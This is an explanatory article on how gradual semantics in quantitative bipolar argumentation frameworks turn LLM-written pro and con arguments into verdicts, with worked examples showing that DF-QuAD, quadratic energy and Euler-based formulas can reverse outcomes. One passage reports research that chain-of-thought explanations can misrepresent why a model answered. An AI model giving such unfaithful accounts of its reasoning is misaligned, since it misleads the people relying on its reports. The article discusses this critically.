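# How the choice of gradual semantics affects language-model decisions built from pro and con arguments

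## How a language model's arguments become a verdict

Computational argumentation is a branch of artificial intelligence that represents a dispute as a network of arguments and uses the network to calculate how strong each argument is. Since 2024, several research groups have combined it with large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT. The language model writes reasons for and against a claim and scores them, and a fixed formula, called a gradual semantics, combines the scores into a verdict. There are several gradual semantics, and because they weigh reasons differently, two of them can return opposite verdicts from the same arguments and scores.

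### Arguments, links and scores

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung described a dispute as a network in which each node is an argument and each arrow is an attack, pointing from one argument to another that it counts against. Later researchers added arrows for support, and then numbers for how strong each argument is. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (2026) traces this history before proposing its own formula.

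The result is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), which applies QBAFs to the review of AI-generated metadata, explains that they are "bipolar" because arguments can support as well as attack one another, and "quantitative" because arguments have numerical strengths. A QBAF has four parts: a finite set of arguments, a list of which argument attacks which, a list of which supports which (no pair may be on both lists), and a function that gives every argument a base score, usually between 0 and 1. The base score is the argument's strength before its attackers and supporters are taken into account.

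A gradual semantics takes these four parts and returns a second number for every argument, its final strength. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) describes an argument as starting at its base score, with supporters pushing it up towards 1 and attackers pushing it down towards 0. The size of each push depends on the supporter's or attacker's own final strength, so in a graph without loops those strengths have to be calculated first. The formula uses only the arrows and numbers, so whether an argument is eloquent, irrelevant or false affects the outcome only through its base score.

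When a system uses the graph to make a decision, one of the arguments is the root claim, the statement it has to decide on. All the other arguments affect the root claim, either directly or through a chain of arguments. The root claim's base score is the prior.

The definition does not specify where base scores come from, so someone or something has to supply them. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* states this explicitly and adds that the strengths in its own system are comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities. It is sensible to treat strengths in other systems with the same caution, because no gradual semantics guarantees that claims with a final strength of 0.75 are true 75% of the time.

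### From a claim to True or False

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues at Imperial College London (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had a language model build such a graph and fill in the scores. They called the method argumentative LLMs, or ArgLLMs, and several later systems build on it. They posted the paper in May 2024 and published it in 2025 at AAAI, a large AI conference. The system does claim verification, which means it labels a statement true or false, sometimes with background information that it should take as given.

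The model first writes one short argument supporting the claim and one attacking it, each in response to a separate prompt. It may reply "N/A" if it finds no convincing argument for that side. If it provides both, the claim and its two arguments form a three-node graph of depth 1. For depth 2, the model also writes a supporting and an attacking argument for each of those two arguments, which brings the total to seven nodes.

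Every graph in the paper is a tree, with exactly one path from each argument to the claim and no loops. An argument therefore counts for the claim if its path to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and against it if the number is odd. For example, attacking an argument that attacks the claim helps the claim, and attacking one that supports it hurts the claim.

Next the model scores each argument it has written. Freedman and colleagues prompt it to act as an analyst and state, from 0% to 100%, how confident it is that the argument makes a compelling case for or against the statement directly above it in the tree. This percentage becomes the argument's base score. An earlier version of the paper, *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Decision-Making* (2024), specifies that the model does this scoring in a separate context window, so it is still scoring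 its own argument but cannot see the exchange in which it wrote it.

This one number reflects both whether the argument is true and whether it bears on its target, so a true but irrelevant argument can get the same score as a relevant but false one. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) offers a variant that scores the two separately. The validity of the argument sets its base score, and the validity of its link to the target sets the weight of that link.

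The claim also needs a base score, which ArgLLMs set in one of two ways. With a neutral prior, the claim starts at 0.5 and the arguments alone determine its final score. With an estimated prior, the claim starts at the model's stated confidence that it is true. The prompt for this is almost word for word the one that Freedman and colleagues use in one of their baselines, which asks the model for its confidence in the claim without generating any arguments. An estimated prior therefore makes the model's direct opinion the starting point, which the arguments then adjust. Freedman and colleagues test four variants, combining two depths with two priors. The largest, depth 2 with an estimated prior, takes thirteen calls to the model: six to write arguments, six to score them and one to estimate the prior.

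A gradual semantics then computes the final strengths without further input from the model. It starts with the leaves, the arguments that nothing attacks or supports, which keep their base scores. In a tree of depth 2, the four leaves adjust the strengths of the two first-level arguments, which in turn adjust the strength of the claim. The verdict is True if the claim's final strength is above 0.5 and False otherwise.

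The paper illustrates depth 1 with a claim about Kepler, adapted from TruthfulQA, a question set that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, scored the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. The claim's final score was 0.75, so it was judged True. Under the formula used in the paper's main experiments, these arguments would raise a claim from a neutral 0.5 only to 0.575. To finish at 0.75, the claim must have started at about 0.71. Mixtral's starting score therefore already favoured True, and the two arguments together added roughly 0.04.

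A second layer could have changed that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacking argument had a rebuttal scored at 0.8 and a supporter scored at 0.5, while the arguments for and against the supporting side cancelled out. The same formula would lower the attacking argument's score from 0.70 to 0.49 and raise the claim's from 0.75 to about 0.81.

The threshold is also a choice. Freedman and colleagues used 0.5, without tuning it, because it suits a true-or-false task and makes testing easy. Han and colleagues also cut at 0.5 but count a claim at exactly 0.5 as True, where an ArgLLM counts it as False. The difference matters because a neutral prior with equally strong arguments on both sides leaves the claim at exactly 0.5, and a model that scores in round percentages can easily produce such a tie. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026), which trains models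 to write and score the arguments, keeps the neutral prior and adds a third verdict, Uncertain.

### What "explainable" and "contestable" mean

Freedman and colleagues report that ArgLLMs are about as accurate as the usual ways of prompting a model. They see the method's added value in verdicts that people can explain and dispute.

They use "explanation" to mean a faithful explanation. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from the same Imperial College group, defines an explanation as faithful if it reflects the true reasoning of the model it explains. An explanation that sounds plausible and helpful is still unfaithful if the model did not follow that reasoning.

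Freedman and colleagues contrast ArgLLMs with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In their version, the model reasons step by step about the claim, and they then pass the reasoning back to the model in a fresh context for a final true or false. The answer does not have to follow from the steps, so the model can write four sentences that point to False and then answer True. Freedman and colleagues cite 2023 work by Miles Turpin and others on explanations of this kind that misrepresent why a model answered as it did. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) repeats the criticism, citing evidence from 2025 that written reasoning can omit factors that affected the output.

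The last step in an ArgLLM is arithmetic. Anyone with the argument tree, the base scores and the formula can recompute the 0.75 in the Kepler case and see which argument moved it. The ArgLLM paper compares this with a decision tree, whose rules both produce the result and explain it. The comparison holds only for the steps after the base scores are assigned. The argument tree doesn't explain why Mixtral gave the attacking argument 0.70 and not 0.60, because that score comes from inside the language model.

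Contestability goes further than explanation because the person who objects must be able to change something. The idea has roots in the European Union's data protection regulation, the GDPR, which gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions about them. Leofante and colleagues distinguish objections by their target. In their example, a simple set of rules denies loans to people with career breaks. An applicant may object to the refusal itself, without challenging the reasoning, or to how the rules treated this case, for instance because the break was parental leave. A regulator may object to the rules in general. If an objection succeeds, the system should provide redress by revising whatever was wrong.

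ArgLLMs address the second of these targets, the reasoning in a particular case. A user who disagrees with a chatbot can argue with it, but can't be sure the reply will change as intended. With an ArgLLM, the user edits the tree. In one of the paper's examples, Mixtral's arguments led to a wrong verdict of False. The attacking argument had a score of 0.9 but rested on a fallacy, and lowering its score to 0.5 changed the verdict to True. At depth 1 with a neutral prior, an edit like this reverses the verdict whenever the supporter's score lies between the attacker's old and new scores. In another example, a user adds a supporting argument that the model had missed, which also changes the verdict from False to True. Freedman and colleagues also prove formal properties about the direction in which such edits can move a claim's strength.

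Each of these corrections repairs only one verdict. The next claim gets a new tree, in which the model may repeat the fallacy. Dejl, Williams and Toni built ArgEval to address this problem. It prepares general trees from policy documents such as clinical guidelines and reuses them across cases, so a correction made for one patient carries over to later patients to whom the same argument applies.

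### The step that no model performs

In an ArgLLM, the language model writes the arguments, scores them and, in half of the variants, supplies the prior. The researchers ran their models with a sampling setting that produces different text from one run to the next. They chose their prompts by testing all nine combinations of three for writing arguments and three for scoring them, and accuracy varied considerably with the choice. The formula, by contrast, is deterministic and applies to every claim alike, and people chose it before the first claim came in.

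Some of the methods that Han and colleagues compare pass the output of the formal reasoning back to a language model, which makes the final judgement. An ArgLLM instead applies a threshold to the formula's output, so the way the formula weighs reasons directly affects the verdict.

Freedman and colleagues used the DF-QuAD semantics in their main experiments and tested another, quadratic energy, in a supplement. In the earlier version of the paper, they wrote that the choice of semantics depends on the application's requirements. A user of the published system can dispute any argument or score, but an objection to the semantics would be about the system as a whole, like one a regulator might raise.

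Dejl, Gorur and Toni (2026), in *ArgLLM-App*, have since put the method into a web application and made the formula a setting, alongside the depth of the tree and the number of arguments on each side. The options are DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and a third formula, the Euler-based semantics. For a given tree, switching formulas leaves the arguments, arrows and base scores unchanged, but the claim's final score may shift while staying on the same side of 0.5, or it may cross to the other side.

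## How the main formulas weigh reasons, and when they reverse a verdict

The prior and the shape of the argument tree determine whether changing the formula can move a claim across 0.5 and reverse the verdict. All the common formulas give the same verdict when the prior is 0.5 and the claim has one argument on each side, with no arguments beneath them. Two formulas can give opposite verdicts from the same scores when one side has a second argument, the prior is not 0.5, or the arguments have attackers and supporters of their own.

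### Combining the reasons, then moving the claim

The common gradual semantics compute an argument's strength in two steps, which Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018) set out in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*. The aggregation function combines the strengths of the argument's attackers and supporters into one number. The influence function then combines that number with the argument's base score to give its final strength. Mossakowski and Neuhaus call such semantics modular because either step can be replaced without changing the other. They examine five functions for each step that suit graphs with both attacks and supports, which makes 25 possible formulas.

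The first step produces a number that is easiest to think of as net support. If it is positive, the supporters outweigh the attackers and the claim's score rises above its base score. If it is negative, the score falls below the base score, and if it is zero, the score doesn't change.

Suppose a claim has two supporters, each of strength 0.5, and one attacker of strength 0.8. Three commonly used aggregation functions each give a different answer.

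The sum adds the supporters' strengths and subtracts the attackers':

net support = (s₁ + s₂ + …) − (a₁ + a₂ + …)

Here the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the supporters win. Mossakowski and Neuhaus describe this as compensation, because a few strong arguments can make up for many weak opposing ones, and vice versa. Every argument counts in full, even if it is similar to others.

The product gives each further argument less to do. One supporter of 0.5 covers half the distance to full support. A second covers half of what remains, so together they reach 0.75 and not 1. In general, the combined strength of a side is 1 minus the product of what its arguments leave uncovered. Subtracting the attackers' combined strength from the supporters' gives:

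net support = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

In the example, the difference is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05, so the attacker narrowly wins. Argument strengths are not probabilities, but the formula that combines them also gives the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. Two arguments of strength 0.5, for example, have a combined strength of 0.75.

The third function, top, keeps only the strongest argument on each side:

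net support = largest s − largest a

The strongest supporter scores 0.5 and the strongest attacker 0.8, which gives 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, a clear win for the attacker. Ten more supporters at 0.5 would not change the result. Mossakowski and Neuhaus call this quality precedence, because only the best argument on each side counts.

For any group of arguments on one side, top gives the lowest combined strength (or ties for it), the sum gives the highest, and the product lies between them. When a side has only one argument, all three give that argument's strength.

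### Five formulas

Kampik, Potyka and colleagues (2024), in *Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, list five semantics built from these parts:

| Formula | Aggregation | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | Product | Linear |
| Quadratic energy (QE) | Sum | 2-Max |
| Euler-based | Sum | Euler-based |
| SD-DF-QuAD | Product | 1-Max |
| Euler-based top (EBT) | Top | Euler-based |

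DF-QuAD and QE are two of the most popular gradual semantics, according to *Argumentation for Common Ground* (Cavatorta and Rago, 2026), which uses argument graphs to look for peace terms acceptable to both sides.

DF-QuAD combines arguments by the product and then moves the claim in a straight line. With w for the base score and n for the net support, the rule is:

if n ≥ 0, final strength = w + (1 − w) × n

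if n < 0, final strength = w − w × |n|

A net support of 0.3 moves the claim 30% of the way from its base score to 1, and a net attack of 0.3 moves it 30% of the way to 0. Freedman and colleagues apply this rule at every node of an ArgLLM tree in their main experiments. This linear rule only works if net support stays between −1 and 1, so it suits DF-QuAD's product, which guarantees that range, but not a sum, which can exceed it.

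DF-QuAD was designed to repair an earlier formula, QuAD, which engineers had been using in software for comparing design options. In *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* (2016), Rago, Toni and colleagues explained that QuAD could make strengths jump. An opinion with very strong attackers and no supporters might have a strength of 0, and adding one very weak supporter could abruptly raise it to a fairly high value. DF-QuAD, in which "DF" stands for "discontinuity-free", removes the jump. Under DF-QuAD, an attacker of strength 1 takes a claim from 0.5 to 0, and adding a supporter of strength 0.01 raises it only to 0.005. Rago and colleagues compared the two formulas in engineering design and online democratic debate, and concluded that either could be useful, depending on the setting.

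One example is a decision about whether a building management system or the users should control a room's ventilation. Every option and argument starts with a strength of 0.5. Two arguments support the management system, one that it saves energy and one that elderly occupants need simpler settings. Three objections attack the second argument. Under DF-QuAD, the objections have a combined strength of 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, which cuts the argument about elderly occupants from 0.5 to 0.0625. The two supporting arguments then have a combined strength of 1 − 0.5 × 0.9375 = 0.53125, which raises the management system from 0.5 to about 0.766. User control has one supporting argument and one attacking argument of equal strength, so it stays at 0.5.

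With QE in place of DF-QuAD, the management system would finish at about 0.650 and still come first, as it does under the other three formulas. The weakened argument about elderly occupants keeps a strength of 0.15 under QE, compared with 0.06 under DF-QuAD. This difference does not change which option comes first here, but it can decide a closer case.

QE dates from 2018, when Nico Potyka introduced it. It adds up the arguments and then applies an influence function that Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, calls p-Max:

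final strength = w − w × h(−n) + (1 − w) × h(n)

where h(x) = xᵖ / (1 + xᵖ) if x is positive, and 0 otherwise

(The report has w where the last term needs 1 − w, a misprint that Kampik and colleagues corrected. With the misprint, a well-supported claim could finish above 1.) QE sets p to 2, which reduces the rule to two short cases:

if n ≥ 0, final strength = 1 − (1 − w) / (1 + n²)

if n < 0, final strength = w / (1 + n²)

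Because QE squares the net support, small differences between the sides have almost no effect. A net support of 0.1 moves the claim's strength 10% of the way to 1 under DF-QuAD, but only about 1% of the way under QE. A net support of 1 moves it all the way under DF-QuAD and half the way under QE. Additional support then has less effect under QE, so a net support of 2 moves the strength 80% of the way, and no finite amount moves it all the way.

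The Euler-based semantics comes from Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018), whose *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs* sets out principles for evaluating arguments in graphs of this kind. It also adds up the arguments, but its influence function uses e, the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718):

final strength = 1 − (1 − w²) / (1 + w × eⁿ)

If n is 0, the formula gives w. The final strength approaches 1 as net support grows without limit, but as net attack grows, eⁿ shrinks towards 0 and the final strength approaches w². A claim that starts at 0.8 can therefore never fall below 0.64, however many arguments attack it.

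The remaining two formulas recombine parts of the earlier ones. SD-DF-QuAD keeps DF-QuAD's product but replaces the straight line with p-Max at p = 1, so a net attack of size a lowers a claim from w to w / (1 + a). Its full name is "squared DF-QuAD", but with p = 1 it involves no squaring. EBT combines top with the Euler-based influence function. Mossakowski and Neuhaus introduced it as "max Euler-based" to get a formula that reaches an answer in any graph, even when arguments attack or support each other in circles. This is no advantage in a tree, where every modular formula reaches its answer in a single pass from the leaves to the root.

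### Why the smallest tree is safe

Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.5, one supporter of strength s and one attacker of strength a. Nothing attacks or supports either argument, so both keep their base scores.

With one pro argument of strength s and one con argument of strength a, sum aggregation gives a net support of s − a. Top aggregation gives the same, because the only argument on each side is also the strongest. Product aggregation gives (1 − a) − (1 − s), which also equals s − a. All five formulas therefore use the same number as input to their influence functions.

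Each influence function returns the base score when that number is 0. For any base score strictly between 0 and 1, a larger number, meaning more net support, always gives a higher final strength. So the claim finishes above 0.5 exactly when the supporter is stronger than the attacker (s > a). If the two are equally strong, the claim stays at 0.5, which an ArgLLM labels False under every formula.

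In the simplest of Freedman and colleagues' four variants, with depth 1 and a neutral prior, a developer could replace DF-QuAD with any of the other four formulas without changing a verdict, because the decision threshold equals the prior. The claim's final strength would still change. With a supporter at 0.9 and an attacker at 0.4, it is 0.75 under DF-QuAD, 0.67 under SD-DF-QuAD, 0.60 under QE and 0.59 under the two Euler formulas. A system that required 0.7 before answering True would therefore do so only under DF-QuAD.

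Two facts follow from the proof. First, with a neutral prior and a single layer of arguments, the verdict depends only on the sign of the net support, however many arguments there are. The influence function then has no effect, so DF-QuAD always gives the same verdict as SD-DF-QuAD, and QE always gives the same verdict as the Euler-based semantics. Second, if every argument in the tree has at most one attacker and at most one supporter, the aggregation functions are interchangeable. All the trees in Freedman and colleagues' experiments meet this condition, at both depths. On those trees, any difference between DF-QuAD and QE must come from the influence function, and EBT is identical to the Euler-based semantics.

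### More than one argument on a side

With a prior of 0.5, DF-QuAD and QE give opposite verdicts on the example with two supporters at 0.5 and an attacker at 0.8. Under DF-QuAD, the supporters' combined strength is 0.75, so the net support is 0.75 − 0.8 = −0.05. The claim's final strength is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475, and the verdict is False. Under QE, the net support is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.8 = 0.2. The claim's final strength is 1 − 0.5 / (1 + 0.04) = 0.519, and the verdict is True.

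Both results are close to 0.5, but the formulas also disagree for many other strengths. Two supporters at 0.5 have a combined strength of 0.5 under top, 0.75 under the product and 1 under the sum. If the attacker's strength is below 0.5, all five formulas return True. If it is at least 0.5 but below 0.75, only EBT returns False. If it is at least 0.75 but below 1, DF-QuAD and SD-DF-QuAD also return False, and only the two formulas that use the sum return True. For two supporters of any equal strength s, the product and the sum give opposite verdicts when the attacker's strength is at least 2s − s² but below 2s.

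The verdict can still reverse when both sides have the same number of arguments. Suppose the supporters score 0.9 and 0.1 and the attackers score 0.55 and 0.55. The sum is 1.0 − 1.1 = −0.1, so QE gives the claim 0.495, which is False. Under the product, the supporters' combined strength is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91 and the attackers' is 1 − 0.45² = 0.7975, so DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.556, which is True. When two sides have the same total, the product gives a higher combined strength to the side with most of its total in one strong argument.

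The gap between the product and the sum widens as arguments get stronger. Under the product, a side with one supporter at 0.9 has a strength of 0.9, with two it has 0.99 and with three 0.999. The side is then saturated, meaning it is so close to its maximum of 1 that further arguments add very little. The sum over the same arguments goes from 0.9 to 1.8 to 2.7.

With a neutral prior and three supporters at 0.9 against one attacker at 0.9, DF-QuAD gives a net support of 0.999 − 0.9 = 0.099 and a final claim strength of 0.55. More supporters can't raise it noticeably, because their combined strength can't exceed 1 and the attacker still subtracts 0.9. QE gives a net support of 1.8 and a final strength of 0.88. Saturation also makes DF-QuAD less sensitive to corrections. If a user lowers one of the three supporters to 0.4, the claim drops from 0.550 to 0.547 under DF-QuAD, and from 0.88 to 0.81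 under QE.

The extreme case is a score of exactly 1. The product for that side then contains the factor 1 − 1 = 0, so the combined strength is 1. As Potyka points out, the other arguments on that side no longer affect the combined value. Suppose a claim with a neutral prior has one attacker at 1, one supporter at 1 and three further supporters at 0.9. Under DF-QuAD, the two sides tie at 1, the claim stays at 0.5, and an ArgLLM would answer False. Under QE, the three extra supporters still count, which gives a net support of 2.7, a final strength of 0.94 and a verdict of True. A language model that tends to answer "100%" could produce such scores quite easily.

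QE also has a ceiling, because its influence curve flattens, but it applies that curve after subtracting the attackers' total strength from the supporters'. Ten supporters and nine attackers, all at 0.9, leave a net support of 0.9, the same as one supporter and no attackers, so the claim rises from 0.5 to 0.72. DF-QuAD saturates each side before subtracting, so the claim ends less than a billionth above 0.5.

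Repetition matters for the same reason. Jin, Kim and colleagues (2026) built *ARGORA*, a system that turns a discussion among several language models playing experts into a set of argument trees. They observe that such discussions often produce paraphrases and near-duplicates, which can cause saturation. ARGORA therefore compares each new argument's text with what the tree already contains, and normally keeps the argument only if it is different enough.

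Summing the strengths of arguments also means that a paraphrase can change the verdict. In the example with an attacker at 0.8, a single supporter at 0.5 leaves the claim at 0.46 under QE. If the model then paraphrases that supporter and scores the paraphrase at 0.5 too, the claim rises to 0.519 and the verdict changes to True, although the paraphrase adds no new reason. Under DF-QuAD, the same paraphrase raises the claim by more, from 0.35 to 0.475, but the verdict stays False. It has no effect under EBT.

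### A prior away from 0.5

With an estimated prior, the formulas can give opposite verdicts even with a single argument. Suppose the prior is 0.8, the model finds no convincing argument for the claim, and it writes one argument against it, scored at 0.7. The net support is −0.7 under all three aggregation functions, so only the influence function can make a difference. It makes a large one:

- DF-QuAD: 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.24, False
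- QE: 0.8 / (1 + 0.49) = 0.537, True
- Euler-based: 1 − 0.36 / (1 + 0.8 × e⁻⁰·⁷) = 0.742, True

SD-DF-QuAD gives 0.8 / 1.7 = 0.471, so the verdict is False. EBT gives the same result as the Euler-based semantics. Adding a supporter would not change these results if the net attack stayed the same, for example with an attacker at 0.9 and a supporter at 0.2.

This is a disagreement about how much it should take to abandon an initial opinion, and the formulas allow an exact answer. Under DF-QuAD, a net attack of size a takes a prior of w down to w(1 − a). That is below 0.5 when a is greater than 1 − 1/(2w). For a prior of 0.8, the limit is 1 − 1/1.6 = 0.375. Under QE, w / (1 + a²) is below 0.5 when a² is greater than 2w − 1. For a prior of 0.8 that means a² above 0.6, so a must exceed about 0.775. Any net attack between 0.375 and 0.775 therefore gives False under DF-QuAD and True under QE. The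 same calculation for other priors gives the net attack that each formula needs to bring a claim down to exactly 0.5:

| Prior | DF-QuAD | SD-DF-QuAD | QE | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 0.447 | 0.762 |
| 0.7 | 0.286 | 0.400 | 0.632 | 3.555 |
| 0.8 | 0.375 | 0.600 | 0.775 | Impossible |
| 0.9 | 0.444 | 0.800 | 0.894 | Impossible |

Under DF-QuAD, a net attack of more than 0.5 always makes the verdict False, even if the model is completely certain of the claim. Under QE, the net attack needed to reverse the verdict approaches 1 as the prior approaches 1, so overturning a nearly certain claim takes one attacker of nearly full strength or several strong ones.

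The Euler-based column follows from the floor at w². If the prior w is about 0.707 or more, w² is at least 0.5, so no amount of attack can produce a False. Potyka calls a formula open-minded if enough evidence can bring a claim's score arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. DF-QuAD and QE are open-minded, but the Euler-based semantics isn't. In his example, a claim at 0.9 faces attackers that also score 0.9. Under QE, the claim falls to about 0.50 with one attacker, 0.01 with ten and practically zero with a hundred. Under the Euler-based semantics, it falls to 0.86 with one attacker and 0.81 with ten, and stays at 0.81 with a hundred.

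In an ArgLLM tree the restriction is even tighter, because the claim has at most one attacker and the net attack cannot exceed 1. Setting n to −1 and then to 1 in the Euler-based formula shows that the arguments can change the verdict only if the prior is between about 0.30 and 0.62. For example, if a user selects this formula with an estimated prior and the model initially puts a claim at 0.65, no arguments in the tree can change the verdict.

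When the prior is close to 0.5, QE replaces the Euler-based semantics as the hardest to reverse, because its squaring shrinks small differences. With a prior of 0.52, a net attack of 0.04 is enough to reverse the verdict under DF-QuAD and 0.13 under the Euler-based semantics, but QE needs more than 0.20.

DF-QuAD, SD-DF-QuAD and QE treat support and attack symmetrically, a property Potyka calls duality. Under DF-QuAD, for example, a claim that starts at 0.2 needs a net support of more than 0.375 to become True, and one that starts at 0.8 needs a net attack of more than 0.375 to become False. The Euler-based semantics lacks duality. In one of Potyka's examples, a supporter raises a claim from 0.5 to 0.65, but an attacker in the mirror-image case lowers a claim from 0.5 only to 0.39. The imbalance matters more for priors further from 0.5: a net support of about 1.53 lifts a prior of 0.2 to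 the threshold, but no amount of attack brings a prior of 0.8 down to it. A system using this formula would therefore reverse a confident rejection more easily than a confident acceptance.

Under the Euler-based semantics, base scores of 0 and 1 never change, so no objection can lower a claim or argument that the model scores at 100%. An attacker of strength 1 lowers the same claim to 0 under DF-QuAD and to 0.5 under QE.

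### A second layer of arguments

A neutral prior keeps the verdict the same across formulas only while the arguments have no attackers or supporters. In a deeper tree, each first-level argument has its own base score, usually well away from 0.5, and the formula determines how much attackers lower that score.

Suppose a claim with a prior of 0.5 has an attacker with a final strength of 0.5 and a supporter with a base score of 0.9. The supporter is under a net attack of 0.6. In a seven-node ArgLLM tree, this could happen if the supporter has a rebuttal scored at 0.8 and a backing argument scored at 0.2, while the two arguments beneath the attacker are equally strong and cancel out.

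Under DF-QuAD the supporter falls to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, below the attacker's 0.5. The net support for the claim is 0.36 − 0.5 = −0.14, and the claim's final score is 0.43. Under QE the supporter falls only to 0.9 / 1.36 = 0.66, so it is still stronger than the attacker. The net support is about 0.16, and the claim's final score is 0.513. The rebuttal therefore makes the verdict False under DF-QuAD but leaves it True under QE, and the same split occurs for any attacker with a final score between 0.36 and 0.66.

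The verdicts differ because QE weakens a criticised argument less than the other formula does, so the supporter is stronger when it reaches the root. The rule at the root does not contribute to this reversal. If the supporter had the same strength under both formulas, the result for the smallest tree would apply and the verdicts would match.

Changing the formula can reverse the verdict in all of Freedman and colleagues' four variants except the one with depth 1 and a neutral prior. Either an estimated prior or a second layer is enough to make a reversal possible.

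The final strengths of the claim in the three worked cases, under all five formulas, are:

| Case | DF-QuAD | SD-DF-QuAD | QE | Euler-based | EBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior 0.5; supporters 0.5 and 0.5; attacker 0.8 | 0.475 False | 0.476 False | 0.519 True | 0.534 True | 0.453 False |
| Prior 0.8; attacker 0.7 | 0.240 False | 0.471 False | 0.537 True | 0.742 True | 0.742 True |
| Prior 0.5; attacker 0.5; supporter 0.9 under a net attack of 0.6 | 0.430 False | 0.529 True | 0.513 True | 0.565 True | 0.565 True |

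SD-DF-QuAD gives the same verdict as DF-QuAD in the first two cases and as QE in the third, so formulas that share an aggregation function can still reach different verdicts. QE and the Euler-based semantics agree in all three cases, but they disagree if the attacker's score in the second case is raised to 0.9, which leaves the claim at 0.44 under QE and 0.73 under the Euler-based semantics. With this case included, every pair of the five formulas reaches opposite verdicts at least once.

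All these scores are invented. They show that reversals are possible and under what conditions, but not how often a language model's scores meet those conditions. Only experiments that change the formula while keeping the trees fixed can measure that.

The same formula can give different verdicts depending on its settings. Potyka gives the linear and p-Max functions a setting, κ, which he calls conservativeness. The net support is divided by κ before it adjusts the base score, so a larger κ keeps every argument closer to its base score. The setting helps scores converge in graphs with loops, but trees converge without it. The standard versions of DF-QuAD and QE set κ to 1.
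Changing it to 2 under DF-QuAD raises the claim's final score in the second case from 0.24 to 0.52, which changes the verdict from False to True.

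## Axioms and human judgement as grounds for choosing a formula

Since two formulas can lead to opposite decisions on the same scores, a developer needs a reason to prefer one. Researchers have mostly looked for that reason in axioms, also called principles, which are general rules a sensible formula should satisfy. The usual axioms rule out many formulas but don't narrow the choice to one. DF-QuAD, QE and the Euler-based semantics each violate some of these axioms, and infinitely many other formulas violate fewer.

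### The principles

Amgoud and Ben-Naim proposed thirteen principles. Some are uncontroversial, such as the rule that an argument's name must not affect its strength. *How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?* (Baroni, Rago and Toni, 2018) collected 29 properties from earlier papers and showed that two broad principles, balance and monotonicity, imply all of them. Their 2019 paper, *From fine-grained properties to broad principles for gradual argumentation*, extended the analysis.

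Both principles compare groups of arguments by pairing them off. Let A be the strengths of a claim's attackers and S the strengths of its supporters. A is at least as strong as S if every supporter has its own attacker that is at least as strong. A is stronger than S, written A > S, if this holds in one direction but not the other. With w for the claim's base score and f for its final strength, balance requires:

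if A = S, then f = w

if A > S, then f < w

if S > A, then f > w

A looser version replaces f < w and f > w with f ≤ w and f ≥ w. Strict balance also requires that f fall below w only if A > S and rise above w only if S > A.

Monotonicity requires a claim's final strength to be at least as high as another's if its base score is at least as high, its supporters are at least as strong and its attackers are no stronger. Strict monotonicity adds that its final strength must be higher if, under those conditions, it is better off on at least one of the three counts.

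Two further principles come from Potyka: open-mindedness, the ability to bring a claim arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, and duality, the equal treatment of support and attack. With n for the net support, duality is:

f(1 − w, −n) = 1 − f(w, n)

Three more of Amgoud and Ben-Naim's principles matter for the choice. Under strict Franklin, called cancellation below, adding an attacker and a supporter of equal strength does not change a claim's strength. Under resilience, a claim with a base score strictly between 0 and 1 never ends at exactly 0 or 1. Under inertia, one new supporter closes at most half of the gap between a claim's strength and 1.

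### Which formulas satisfy them

The table applies to claims with a base score strictly between 0 and 1.

| Principle | DF-QuAD | QE | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance, looser version | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Balance | No | Yes | Yes |
| Strict balance | No | No | No |
| Monotonicity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Strict monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cancellation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Duality | Yes | Yes | No |
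| Open-mindedness | Yes | Yes | No |
| Resilience | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inertia | No | No | Only with 2 in place of e |

DF-QuAD violates balance and strict monotonicity because of saturation. Once each side has an argument of strength 1, a second attacker should lower the claim's strength but has no effect. If every argument has a strength below 1, DF-QuAD satisfies both principles, and resilience as well.

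DF-QuAD breaks cancellation even with moderate scores. An attacker of 0.5 lowers a claim from 0.5 to 0.25. If the claim then gains another attacker and a supporter, both at 0.5, it rises to 0.375 instead of staying at 0.25. Amgoud and Ben-Naim list DF-QuAD as satisfying this principle, but the example shows that it doesn't.

QE violates the inertia axiom. One supporter of strength 1 raises a claim from 0.1 to 0.55, which closes half of the gap to 1. A second raises it to 0.82, above the maximum of 0.775 under inertia.

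The Euler-based semantics violates open-mindedness because a claim's strength can't fall below w², and duality because it responds more strongly to support than to attack. Amgoud and Ben-Naim designed it to satisfy inertia, and the version in their 2018 article does, because it raises 2 to the power of the net support. Potyka and most later papers use e instead, which violates inertia. With e, two supporters of strength 1 raise a claim from 0.5 to 0.84, and a third raises it to 0.932, above the 0.920 that inertia allows.

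### Why several formulas survive

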